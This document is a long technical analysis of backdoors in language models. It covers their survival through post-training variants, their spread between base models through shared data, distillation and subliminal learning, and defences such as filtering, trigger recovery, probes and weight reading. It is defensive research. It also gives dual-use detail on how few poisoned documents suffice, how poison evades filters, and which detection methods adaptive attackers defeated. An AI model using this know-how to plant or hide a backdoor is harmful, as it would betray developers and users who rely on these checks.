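The best way to use several variants is to run a command only when all of them agree to it. One clean variant can then block the attack. If the base is compromised and each variant independently keeps the backdoor with probability $s = 0.9$, the chance that at least one of five variants is clean is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. At $s = 0.2$, it is 99.97%. Unlike majority voting, this rule never makes an attack easier than it would be against a single variant.

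Requiring variants to agree before the system acts makes it less useful. Variants also disagree for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, particularly if the developer has deliberately made them different, and each disagreement delays the task or requires a person's attention. A developer could reserve the rule for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as running downloaded code or sending files outside the company, and let a single model handle routine actions such as listing a directory.

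Comparison is far less useful for testing before release. Without the trigger, a backdoored variant and a clean one should give equally good answers, so comparing them would not reveal the backdoor, however many inputs were tried. Knight and Leveson discuss a similar shortcut in software testing, in which engineers run two versions of a program on many inputs and accept any output that matches. This saves them from working out the right answers, but the tests miss any fault that both versions share.

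Comparing variants post-trained from the same base can reveal a backdoor if the inputs happen to include the trigger and some post-training recipes have removed the backdoor. Inputs are more likely to include the trigger by chance if it is ordinary text, such as a common kind of file path, than if it is a rare string that appears only when an attacker places it. A developer could replay a large sample of real requests through all the variants and investigate cases where one proposes a much riskier action than the others. If every variant kept the backdoor, they would all propose the same risky action, and the developer would see no disagreement.

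The developer can also compare the variants' weights instead of their outputs. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtracted a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and found that the main directions of the difference correspond to behaviours that fine-tuning had added. This method should help find a backdoor planted during post-training. But a backdoor inherited from the base is in both sets of weights, so the subtraction would remove most of it unless post-training had changed how it works.

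Another proposal is to merge several models into one. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, reported that merging a backdoored model with similar models greatly weakened the backdoor, even when the other models weren't entirely secure. This is encouraging when each model has a different backdoor or none. For variants of one compromised base, the arithmetic is less favorable. If variant $i$ has weights $\theta_0 + \Delta_i$, where $\theta_0$ is the base and $\Delta_i$ is what its post-training changed, the average of $N$ variants is

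$$\theta_0 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i.$$

Averaging the weights of $N$ variants keeps the base at full strength but shrinks a change that only one recipe made to $1/N$ of its size. It could therefore weaken the effect of the one recipe that had removed the backdoor. A model's behavior doesn't change linearly with its weights, so this doesn't prove that the method fails, but it is a reason to test it on such variants.

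### Faults that begin in post-training

Varied recipes do protect against faults introduced in post-training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports that an attacker could plant a fully working backdoor during DPO alone by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 2% of the preference pairs, on prompts containing the trigger. A variant trained on preference data from another source wouldn't have this backdoor, and one trained without preference data, like the Olmo 3 model that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, couldn't acquire it.

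To see how much this protection is worth, suppose each recipe independently introduces a serious fault with probability $f$. The probability that all $N$ variants have some serious fault, whether from the base or from post-training, is

$$p\,\big(s + (1-s)f\big)^N + (1-p)\,f^N.$$

With $p$ and $f$ both at 1% and $s$ at 0.9, a single variant has a 1.9% chance of being faulty, and five variants have a 0.59% chance of all being faulty. Post-training alone would make all five faulty only 1 time in 10 billion, so almost all the remaining risk comes from the base. If a developer's main worry is bad post-training data, five variants are an excellent precaution.

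Adding more ordinary variants reduces the remaining risk slowly. At $s = 0.9$, it takes 22 variants to bring the risk from 0.59% to below 0.1%. Two truly independent bases, with one variant of each, would protect against inherited backdoors as well as 46 variants of one base.

A recipe that works against the backdoor is worth much more than another ordinary one. If the recipes have different survival probabilities $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and still act independently, the chance that every variant inherits a usable backdoor is

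$$p\,s_1 s_2 \cdots s_N.$$

Suppose four recipes each leave the backdoor usable with probability 0.9 and the fifth with probability 0.05, independently of one another. The probability that all five variants are compromised is about 3.3%, one-eighteenth of the 59% it would be if all five recipes were ordinary. A developer using only ordinary recipes would need 33 of them to get the probability that low. This favors choosing recipes that train against different things. For example, one agent's SFT data could include many examples of refusing to run unknown scripts, and another's could include examples of refusing to send credentials to an unfamiliar address.

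Such a recipe works only if the developer has roughly guessed the target behaviour, though they don't need to guess the trigger. The resulting variant must also be able to block an action on its own. If it is one of five voters, the other four can outvote it, and most of the benefit is lost. Further training could also bring back a backdoor that the recipe had suppressed but not removed.

### The missing experiment

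The model's most important unknown is how often a backdoor survives across many post-training recipes. No published study appears to have measured this by poisoning one base model during pretraining and then putting it through many different recipes. Several studies come close. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024) describes an attacker who wants every model built on a poisoned pretrained model to inherit the backdoor, but who doesn't know what the later task will be. In *BadPre* (2021), users fine-tune a backdoored language model for their own tasks, and the trigger is then very likely to make the resulting model give wrong predictions. These attacks show that one poisoned model can affect many products, but they vary the task more than the training method, and they alter the pretrained model directly instead of poisoning web text. The replication of *Sleeper Agents* used two recipes on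 each poisoned model, but it planted the backdoors in models that had already been post-trained.

Chang and colleagues used many bases and kept the post-training recipe nearly constant. A study of inherited backdoors could keep most of that structure, but it would use a few poisoned bases and vary the recipe substantially. Pretraining three bases on the same poisoned corpus from different seeds would show whether a result depends on a single pretraining run, and an unpoisoned base would serve as a control.

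Planting several backdoors in each base would save much computing. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) put two of Zhang and colleagues' backdoors, one that produces gibberish and one that extracts the prompt, into a single pretraining run alongside several unrelated experiments. A study of several post-training recipes could add a harmless stand-in for a malicious command and give each behaviour its own trigger. The backdoors might interfere with one another, so the researcher would also want at least one base with only one backdoor.

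About ten recipes would cover the main differences. Only some should include SFT data from the trigger's own setting. Some should use DPO, others RLHF, and others only reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, with both short and long runs. At least one should train directly against each target behaviour. Each recipe should be run at least twice, with its examples in a different order each time, because otherwise chance could look like a difference between recipes.

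The researcher would then give every variant the same inputs, with and without the trigger, and sample many outputs for each. The researcher should report which variants misbehaved on each input, not just average attack success rates, so that others can calculate how often a majority or a whole set fails together. The researcher should also decide in advance what counts as a usable backdoor, both for an attacker with one chance and for an attacker with many.

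The experiment would take modest compute by the standards of pretraining research. With roughly the compute requirements of Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agents, three bases, each post-trained once with each of ten recipes, would take about 8,200 processor-hours, including 3,000 for post-training. Running every recipe twice would bring the total to about 11,200, not counting the controls.

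Testing ten recipes would still leave $s$ quite uncertain. Even if a backdoor survived all ten, and they were a fair sample of the recipes developers use, the 95% lower confidence limit for $s$ would be $0.05^{1/10}$, or about 0.74. The chance that five new recipes all left a backdoor in a compromised base could be anywhere from 22% to 100%. A recipe that removed the backdoor from all three bases would be more immediately useful, because a developer could add it to a set of variants and give the resulting model a veto.

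## How the same poison can reach a second base model

Pretraining a second base model protects against an inherited backdoor only if whatever poisoned the first did not also poison the second. The two models therefore need separate data, as well as separate staff and infrastructure so that one insider or compromised script can't alter both. Neither model can receive text, weights or output probabilities from the other, and they can't both receive them from a third model.

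A base model retrained on the same corpus with a new random seed can still acquire the backdoor. All three 1.7-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained this way had it, though at very different strengths.

Even a small overlap in the sources of poisoning can make it much more likely that two base models are both poisoned. If each has a 1% chance of being poisoned, and the two are independent, the chance that both are poisoned is 0.01%. If one poisoning in ten comes from a source that both share, that chance rises to about 0.11%, eleven times as high.

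### Two corpora from the same web

Two developers who build their corpora separately will probably both start from Common Crawl and Wikipedia. Dolma draws on both. FineWeb, which Hu and colleagues poisoned, consists of filtered Common Crawl pages.

Using different filters gives limited protection, because the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the corpus. Suppose an attacker publishes 2,000 documents and two developers' filters each keep a random 16% of them. Each corpus then contains about 320, more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor. Only about 51 documents are in both, so comparing the corpora would reveal little shared poison, although both models might have the same backdoor. Dividing one crawl at random between two bases has a similar flaw, since each base still gets about half the poisoned documents.

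### Reused datasets and weights

Developers also share smaller datasets. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) lists six public collections of worked reasoning, the most popular of which had about 76,000 downloads a month. The researchers poisoned this kind of data by changing the reasoning but not the questions or the correct final answers. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on this data showed the attacker's chosen behaviour, such as recommending a product or writing insecure code, more than 70% of the time on tasks absent from the training data. The training also raised scores on three reasoning benchmarks by 10 to 15%, so a developer would have a reason to keep the poisoned data.

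If a developer post-trained two bases on such a dataset, both could acquire the same fault, even if they had been pretrained separately. The Olmo 3 team included worked reasoning in the middle stage of pretraining, so a popular dataset could also become part of the base itself.

A supposedly new base may also start from an older model's weights. Cursor, for example, openly continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on code. The resulting model doesn't count as an independent base because it descends from Kimi K2.5. Souly and colleagues' Pythia runs showed that extra pretraining may not remove a backdoor.

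Merging can carry a backdoor mainly between variants of the same base model, because averaging weights requires models of the same shape and generally works best when they have a common ancestor. Arora and colleagues found that merging can weaken a backdoor, but the merged model is no longer independent of any model that went into it. A developer who merges a compromised variant into the reserve model makes the reserve less independent, even if the merged model tests clean.

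### Text written by a compromised model

Model-written text can connect developers who share neither a corpus nor weights. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning data was used to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, so two separate model families learned from the same teacher.

Ordinary poison seldom spreads through training data written by a poisoned model. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) used poisoned models to write training data and found the poison in less than 0.1% of it. They attribute this to the questions developers ask the model. At most 0.24% of the questions in the datasets they examined concerned a poisoned subject, so the model rarely had occasion to give a poisoned answer. Putting more poison in the first model would not make such questions more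 common.

This is more reassuring for a backdoor with a rare trigger than for a planted belief, because a secret string would probably not appear in any of the questions. But 0.24% of a dataset of 939,343 questions is about 2,250, and if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, that many slanted answers might be enough to pass on a belief. Liang and colleagues also designed a poison meant to spread through model-written data, and it affected the second model about as strongly as the first.

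### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can imitate the teacher's text or match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The probabilities contain far more information, including how likely the teacher was to choose tokens that don't appear in its text.

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled each of six backdoored Llama 2 models into a clean one by training the clean student to match its teacher's probabilities on a public set of instructions that rarely or never contained the triggers. The backdoors worked on 10% to 93% of triggered inputs in the teachers but on less than 6% in the students. Backdoors that the researchers designed to survive distillation reached about 60% in the students.

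Mansurov and colleagues used a backdoor modelled on that design, which makes the model refuse ordinary requests. They compared the two kinds of distillation, using ordinary instructions as prompts:

| Teacher | Student | Refusals after training on the teacher's text | Refusals after matching its probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | Same model | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | Qwen, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 19.0% |
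| Gemma, 4 billion | Same model | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | Gemma, 2 billion | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The smaller students did not start from the teacher's weights, so a backdoor can pass to a different model through the teacher's output probabilities alone. However, each student came from the same family as its teacher. Matching probabilities is simplest when both models use the same vocabulary, so a backdoor is less likely to spread this way between unrelated base models. It is most likely to spread when a developer distills one model to build a cheap second one.

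The outcome is different if the distillation prompts contain the trigger. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, put a trigger in 150 of 3,000 prompts. When it always came at the end of the prompt, students from three model families gave the planted refusal on 95% to 97% of triggered inputs. The researchers also trained students without a teacher, using the same prompts with human-written answers, except that triggered prompts were paired with the planted refusal. The Llama and Gemma students refused on 87% to 93% of triggered inputs, while the smaller Qwen student refused on about 10%. In two of the three families, the poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor. A developer who replaced the teacher but kept the poisoned prompt-and-response pairs would plant it again.

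The Gemma teachers reacted to the backdoor trigger anywhere in a prompt, but students trained with it at the end reacted only when it appeared at the end. A developer who finds a backdoor in one base and tests a second with the same input could therefore wrongly conclude that the second is clean.

### Subliminal learning

Some traits pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered the responses by format, so the training data never mentioned the animal. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues used a stricter version of this filter that accepts only lists of whole numbers and rejects 13 numbers with strong cultural associations.

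A student fine-tuned on the numbers was more likely to name the animal as its favourite. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The effect did not occur when teacher and student came from different bases, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

A short calculation suggests why the starting model matters. Suppose the student has parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, the teacher's output scores differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the parameters. An update of step size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The part of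 that movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

$$\Delta \cdot \big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. In a student from another base, the same parameters have different functions, so copying the teacher's outputs won't necessarily move that student in the direction $\Delta$. The calculation assumes small changes and access to the output scores. Sampled text is a noisier signal, so training on it may not have a visible effect.

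The effect is unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher got its trait from a prompt. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer is typically absent when fine-tuning updates all the weights. It can be strong under low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. A developer who updates all the weights may therefore be less exposed.

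A backdoor can also pass this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a certain kind of name. They had it write number sequences, kept the half most characteristic of the teacher, and trained students from the same base on the teacher's probabilities for about 90,000 of them. The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of triggered prompts and the students on 23.5%. Neither answered in French without the trigger. When the researchers trained students on the teacher's text alone, they needed 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17.0%. They also limited LoRA to one type of layer, which strengthened the transfer but, they acknowledge, is not standard practice.

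The experiments did not test the backdoor on a different base, but they did test another trait, the ability to count letters. A teacher model trained for this answered unrelated questions, and training on those answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base from 27.3% to 44.1%. A student with another company's base scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control, although it could learn the task from direct training.

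These results suggest that if post-training removes a backdoor from one variant of a base model, that variant may partly relearn it from training data written by a variant that still has it. A fault introduced by one variant's post-training could spread in the same way, even though using different post-training recipes would otherwise have confined it to that variant. The students in these experiments started from the original model, not from a sibling with different post-training, so transfer between real variants may be weaker. Still, filtering out suspicious content would not reliably prevent it.

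### Signals that cross between families

Using a separate base doesn't fully protect a model either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary instructions instead of numbers. They prompted a teacher model to favour a chosen target, such as a country or a politician, and to answer briefly. They then removed every response in which a pattern search or another model detected a reference to the target or approval of it. The remaining responses looked like a dataset for teaching short answers.

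Student models from other families still acquired the preference. After training on 20,000 responses from a Gemma teacher, a Llama model named one planted target as its favourite in 74% of answers and a Qwen model did so in 96%. For a second target, the figures were 40% for Llama and 12% for Qwen. Models trained on clean responses never named either target. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, so a slight slant in one model's prose can influence a different model trained on it. If so, ordinary prose can carry a signal between families that number lists can't.

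None of the 11 defences the researchers tested on the data reliably stopped the attack. GPT-4.1 named one target in 44% of its answers when another model had paraphrased every response in the data, and in 64% when the researchers had only removed a random tenth of the data. They also planted a preference that appeared mainly when a prompt mentioned a particular person. So a second base model trained on the first one's prose could acquire both its opinions and some conditional behaviour.

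The threat to pretraining is less clear. In the main experiments, all the training examples were poisoned. When the researchers added clean ones, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 in a set of 10,000. This is the reverse of what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, and it suggests that a small amount of slanted text in a large corpus would have little effect. Feng and colleagues also found that Phantom Transfer, like subliminal learning, tends to be stronger under LoRA.

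### When clean data strengthens the poison

When a developer has to use model-written text, mixing in clean data as a precaution can help a backdoor transfer. Clarke and colleagues used a teacher model that always answered in German to write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing a particular first name. A student trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists from prompts without that name, the student answered in German on 72.0% of prompts containing the name and on none of the others. More training on the poison alone did not produce this result, and twenty times as much poison gave German answers at most 4.0% of the time.

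Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task with the trigger, so training can't separate the two, and the model associates the trait mainly with the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the task is not responsible, which leaves the trigger. They express this in a simple regression model, where the fraction of the trait that appears on triggered prompts is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

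Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, $q$ is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, and $a$ and $c$ are constants. With the researchers' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, $L$ is 3% for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% with 100,000 matching clean lists added. If the clean data is unrelated ($q = 0$), $L$ stays at 3%. Likewise, the German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions.

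Beyond subliminal learning, clean examples also strengthened a planted historical persona, mild misalignment and a backdoor in an image classifier. This strengthening may explain part of the conflict with *Phantom Transfer*. In most of that paper's experiments, no trigger distinguished poisoned examples from clean ones, so clean data could only contradict the poison. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all their examples, clean data no longer strengthened the poison.

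A developer with two bases therefore can't conclude that a shared dataset is safe by training one base on that dataset alone and finding no backdoor. The same examples could plant a backdoor in the second base if its training mix contains a matching clean set. How far this applies to pretraining is unknown, because the experiments used small models, mostly trained with LoRA, and did not test pretraining.

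### What a second base costs

On the Olmo 3 team's timings, 47 days for pretraining and nine for post-training, a second base with its own post-training adds 56 days, while another variant of the first adds nine. The table compares the options, assuming that each base has a 1% chance of being poisoned and that each recipe independently leaves a backdoor usable with probability 0.9:

| Arrangement | Days on the cluster | Chance that every model is compromised |
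|---|---|---|
| One base, one variant | 56 | 0.90% |
| One base, five variants | 92 | 0.59% |
| Two bases, every poisoning shared | 112 | 0.81% |
| Two bases, half shared | 112 | 0.41% |
| Two bases, a tenth shared | 112 | 0.09% |
| Two bases, none shared | 112 | 0.008% |

Two bases trained on the same poisoned corpus take more days than five variants of one base and give less protection. Two fully separate bases protect much better, and matching them would take 46 variants of one base and 461 days, much longer than training the two bases. Separate bases have this advantage only if backdoors usually survive post-training. If post-training recipes left backdoors usable only 20% of the time, five variants would protect slightly better than two separate bases and take 20 fewer days.

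The table counts only computing time. Separate data collection, staff and infrastructure cost extra, and a developer who skimps on them ends up closer to the row where every poisoning is shared. Preventing the two models from training on each other's output is cheaper, but it rules out building the second one by distillation.

A developer can avoid the cost of pretraining a second base by downloading another company's. Different staff will have built it on different infrastructure, but the developer has to trust another supplier, and the two bases may still share web pages, public datasets or a teacher model. The developer could instead pretrain a smaller second base from scratch and use it only to review risky actions. It would be less capable than the main model, but recognizing that a command sends credentials to a stranger might not require the ability to do the main model's work.

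Dividing the text between the two bases by website separates them better than dividing it at random, because an attacker who controls a few sites then reaches only one base. Someone who posts on many sites can still reach both. Halving the amount of text might be tolerable, since half of Dolma would be about 1.5 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter for a 7-billion-parameter model. Losing variety could be worse if one base got most of the code or the scientific papers. A developer could also restrict one base to text archived before a certain date, which would exclude any poison published later but leave the model's knowledge out of date.

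Branching early saves little training time, while branching later can leave both models with the same backdoor. Suppose a corpus contains 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the developer trains one model for the first fifth of the run, then continues it as two models on different data. At the split, both have read about 100 of the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues saw no successful attacks with that number, but the shared stage saves only about nine of the 47 days. Branching at the halfway point saves nearly 24 days, but by then both models have read about 250 poisoned documents, enough for a simple backdoor. Later clean training might weaken the backdoor in one or both models.

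## Finding and removing a backdoor in a base model

Inheritance can also work in the developer's favour, because removing a backdoor from the base before post-training removes it from every variant. In the probability model for five variants, the chance that all five inherit a usable backdoor was $ps^5$, where $p$ is the chance that the base is compromised and $s$ the chance that a recipe leaves the backdoor usable. If a cleaning step removes the backdoor with probability $r$, this becomes

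$$(1-r)\,p\,s^5.$$

With $p$ at 1% and both $s$ and $r$ at 0.9, the risk falls from 0.59% to 0.059%. A developer who only added ordinary variants would need 27 of them to reach that level. Cleaning also lowers the chance that at least one variant is compromised, while adding variants raises it.

The hard part is making $r$ large when the developer doesn't know the trigger, the target behaviour, or whether the base has a backdoor.

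### Searching the training data

The earliest place to stop a backdoor is the corpus. Banerjee and Aarne work out how accurate a filter would have to be. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and the filter catches 99.9% of them, the attacker has to publish

$$\frac{250}{1-0.999} = 250{,}000$$

documents. They put this at 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the 100 trillion tokens they assume for a very large model. If the filter catches 99%, the attacker needs 25,000 documents. One person would struggle to write that many, but a language model would not take long.

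The calculation treats each document's chance of passing the filters as independent. In practice, documents produced in the same way tend to pass or fail together, so an attacker who finds a style that passes may need little more than the original 250 documents. This is one reason Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret.

False alarms are the other difficulty. In a corpus the size of Dolma, which has about 4.4 billion documents, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would flag about 44 million of them, along with at most a few hundred poisoned ones. Nobody could read that many, so the developer would have to discard them all without learning whether there had been an attack. Losing a random 1% of the corpus would do little harm, but a filter aimed at text that recommends running downloaded scripts would also remove many genuine installation guides, making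 the model worse at installing software.

Some poisoned documents are easier to filter out than others. Documents that end in random tokens have very high perplexity, so a simple check would find them. But the stated rules that worked best for Hu and colleagues were ordinary technical prose, and their more effective trigger was a kind of file path that also appears in innocent text. Removing duplicates helps against an attacker who posts the same page many times, but 250 separately written documents may share only a few words, as many harmless documents do. With indirect poisoning, the trigger and the target response need not appear in the corpus at all.

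Provenance records are more useful after an attack than before one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing each document's web address and collection time, a log of every filter and change applied to it, and, for synthetic text, the name of the model that wrote it. These records don't reveal malice, since a page on the attacker's own site would have an accurate record. But once a developer has found a trigger or a planted behaviour, they can use the records to trace where the responsible documents came from, what else came from the same sites, and which other models were trained on them. Banerjee and Aarne consider finding the documents behind a known behaviour more tractable than filtering for unknown ones. They also suggest canary tests, in which the developer plants known malicious samples to check that the filters still catch them. These tests would expose an insider who had replaced a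 filter with a weaker one.

In a post on the forum LessWrong about several hundred models they had backdoored, Hughes, Xing and colleagues assume that the defender doesn't have the training data. They argue that outside auditors rarely get it, and that it is so easy to check that a competent attacker would hide the evidence. The first reason is sound and applies to anyone who downloads a finished base model. The second seems wrong for a corpus of trillions of tokens, where poison doesn't need much hiding.

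### Testing the model's behaviour

The simplest test of a model is to give it many inputs and examine the outputs, which requires no access to its weights. This test has almost no chance of finding a backdoor with a rare trigger. If the trigger is a particular sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are $50{,}000^3$, or 125 trillion, sequences to try. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that such tests are unlikely to find even a basic backdoor.

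Clumsy poisoning may have side effects. Hughes and colleagues compared their backdoored models with models fine-tuned on clean data. Scores on three benchmarks barely changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, shifted by about −7.5 to +10 points. The backdoored models were also easier to jailbreak by ordinary means. The researchers found it easy to tell that these models were odd, but they had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning with little compute and had clean models for comparison. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining did about as well on benchmarks as clean ones, and a developer with only one base model has no clean version to compare it with.

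Tests on a raw base model can miss a backdoor even when they include the right trigger. Most of Hu and colleagues' poisoned bases rarely showed the planted behaviour until SFT had trained them to act as agents. To get around this, the developer can run a short trial SFT on a copy of the base, in the format of the intended product, then test the copy and discard it. If the tests reveal a trigger, the developer removes the backdoor from the original base before making any variants.

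The trial data should teach the format and the basic skill without training against suspicious behaviour. An SFT set with many examples of the model refusing unknown scripts might suppress the backdoor the developer is looking for, and a later variant trained without those examples would still have it. Two or three trials in different formats would be better than one, because a backdoor might appear in a coding agent but not in a chatbot. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing at every checkpoint, including during post-training, which would also show when a behaviour first became visible.

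### Recovering the trigger

Trigger recovery is the attempt to work out which input activates a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues argue that this is impossible unless the defender knows the target behaviour. Models already have many conditional behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when told to, so a search for any unusual reaction would return mostly harmless ones.

The search was difficult even though they gave themselves that advantage. The models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the target behaviours were complying with harmful requests and steering the sentiment of a response. GCG, an automatic search that uses the model's gradients to assemble a string that produces a chosen behaviour, recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time and instead found strings that worked as ordinary jailbreaks. A method that also used curvature, to measure how sharply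 a token interferes with the weights responsible for refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

Trying tokens one at a time did better in one respect. When the researchers tested 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, the planted trigger had a high attack success rate (ASR) in most models. But many tokens that nobody had planted also had a high ASR. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute words produced harmful responses. Blocking one recovered string at the input would therefore not make such a model safe. But a defender may be able to train the backdoor away without the exact trigger if a substitute activates the same mechanism.

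Results from a public competition were no better. Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that gradient-based methods in the Trojan Detection Challenge recovered about 16% of the planted triggers in Pythia models, roughly what the organizers got by sampling sentences at random.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. It gets the model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorized, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks those strings by their effects on the model's output and attention, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Khilar reports that what appears to be the same scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms. When the target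 behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one output to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of the six models tested.

The scanner depends on the model reproducing its poisoned training data, and a later test casts doubt on whether it will. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional series. When the model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. The paper's own detector ranked that text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers, and the text would not have activated the backdoor. The scanner was designed mainly for triggers that are fixed strings, while this one was a manner of speaking, so the test shows a limit of the method more than a general failure.

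Poison from pretraining should be harder to extract than poison from fine-tuning, because it makes up so little of what the model has learned. If a base model wrote poisoned text as often as its corpus contained it, a developer would have to sample about 1,000 texts to expect one poisoned example at a poison rate of 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues trained, where 250 poisoned documents were 0.00016% of the data, the developer would have to sample about 600,000. A large developer could generate that many, but would then have to find the one poisoned text among them, and many of the others would also look strange.

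### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces vectors of numbers called activations. A linear probe scores an input by multiplying its activation vector $h(x)$ by a fixed direction. The simplest way to choose the direction is to take the average activations for two contrasting sets of examples and subtract one from the other:

$$\text{score}(x) = (\bar h_{1} - \bar h_{2})\cdot h(x).$$

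In 2024, MacDiarmid and other researchers at Anthropic applied such probes to models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The probes worked even when the contrasting examples were generic and unrelated to the trigger.

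An AUROC of 99% still allows many false alarms when triggers are rare. If a developer sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary inputs exceed it, and the trigger appears in one input per million, the detector will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every input that contains the trigger. The developer could use an alarm to send the request to a second check, but not to shut the system down.

The larger problem with using a probe to audit a base model is that it can detect a backdoor only when the input contains the trigger. A probe can be used to monitor a deployed model, where an attacker will eventually supply the trigger, but not to certify beforehand that the model has no backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this general kind of monitoring because they doubt that any audit will give certainty.

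The 2024 probes were tested on backdoors planted by fine-tuning. In September 2026, *LLM Forensics* examined backdoors from pretraining, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but switching off a feature that detected the trigger did not always stop the backdoor. Removing other features, later in the model's processing, did suppress it, and some of those features made the model change language without any trigger.

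This is good evidence that a backdoor from pretraining leaves a readable trace, but weaker evidence that an auditor could find the backdoor. The researchers already knew the triggers and picked out features by comparing triggered prompts with controls. Khilar cites an attempt to find unknown triggers using sparse autoencoders, which succeeded on toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

A backdoor may also have no separate component that looks out of place. In the same family of models, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the parts of the model that respond to the trigger largely overlap with those that normally determine the output language. A developer who removed those parts to eliminate the backdoor might also remove the model's ability to produce French.

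### Reading the weights

A developer can look for a backdoor without running the model at all. Khilar's method starts by subtracting the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. It then measures how strongly this difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw measurements are nearly useless, because any two fine-tuned versions of one base tend to change the same tokens most. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the rankings from two unrelated clean models. The solution was to compare the suspect's score $s_v$ for each token $v$ with the mean $\mu_v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$ of that score in a few clean fine-tuned models:

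$$z_v = \frac{s_v - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}.$$

The token with the highest $z_v$ is the suspected trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, across two small models of different design, this token was part of the real trigger. After correcting for differences in the overall size of the changes, the method flagged none of six clean models. Five clean models are enough for the comparison, and they don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect model.

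The method has two serious weaknesses. Khilar tested it against attackers who knew about it, and two of them defeated it completely, one without weakening the backdoor or the model's ordinary accuracy. The method also finds something that accompanies the backdoor but doesn't cause it. After Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered inputs. No one has tested the method on a model much larger than a billion parameters, and other methods that read weights have done worse as models grew. Khilar cites one whose AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.65 (0.5 is guessing) between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

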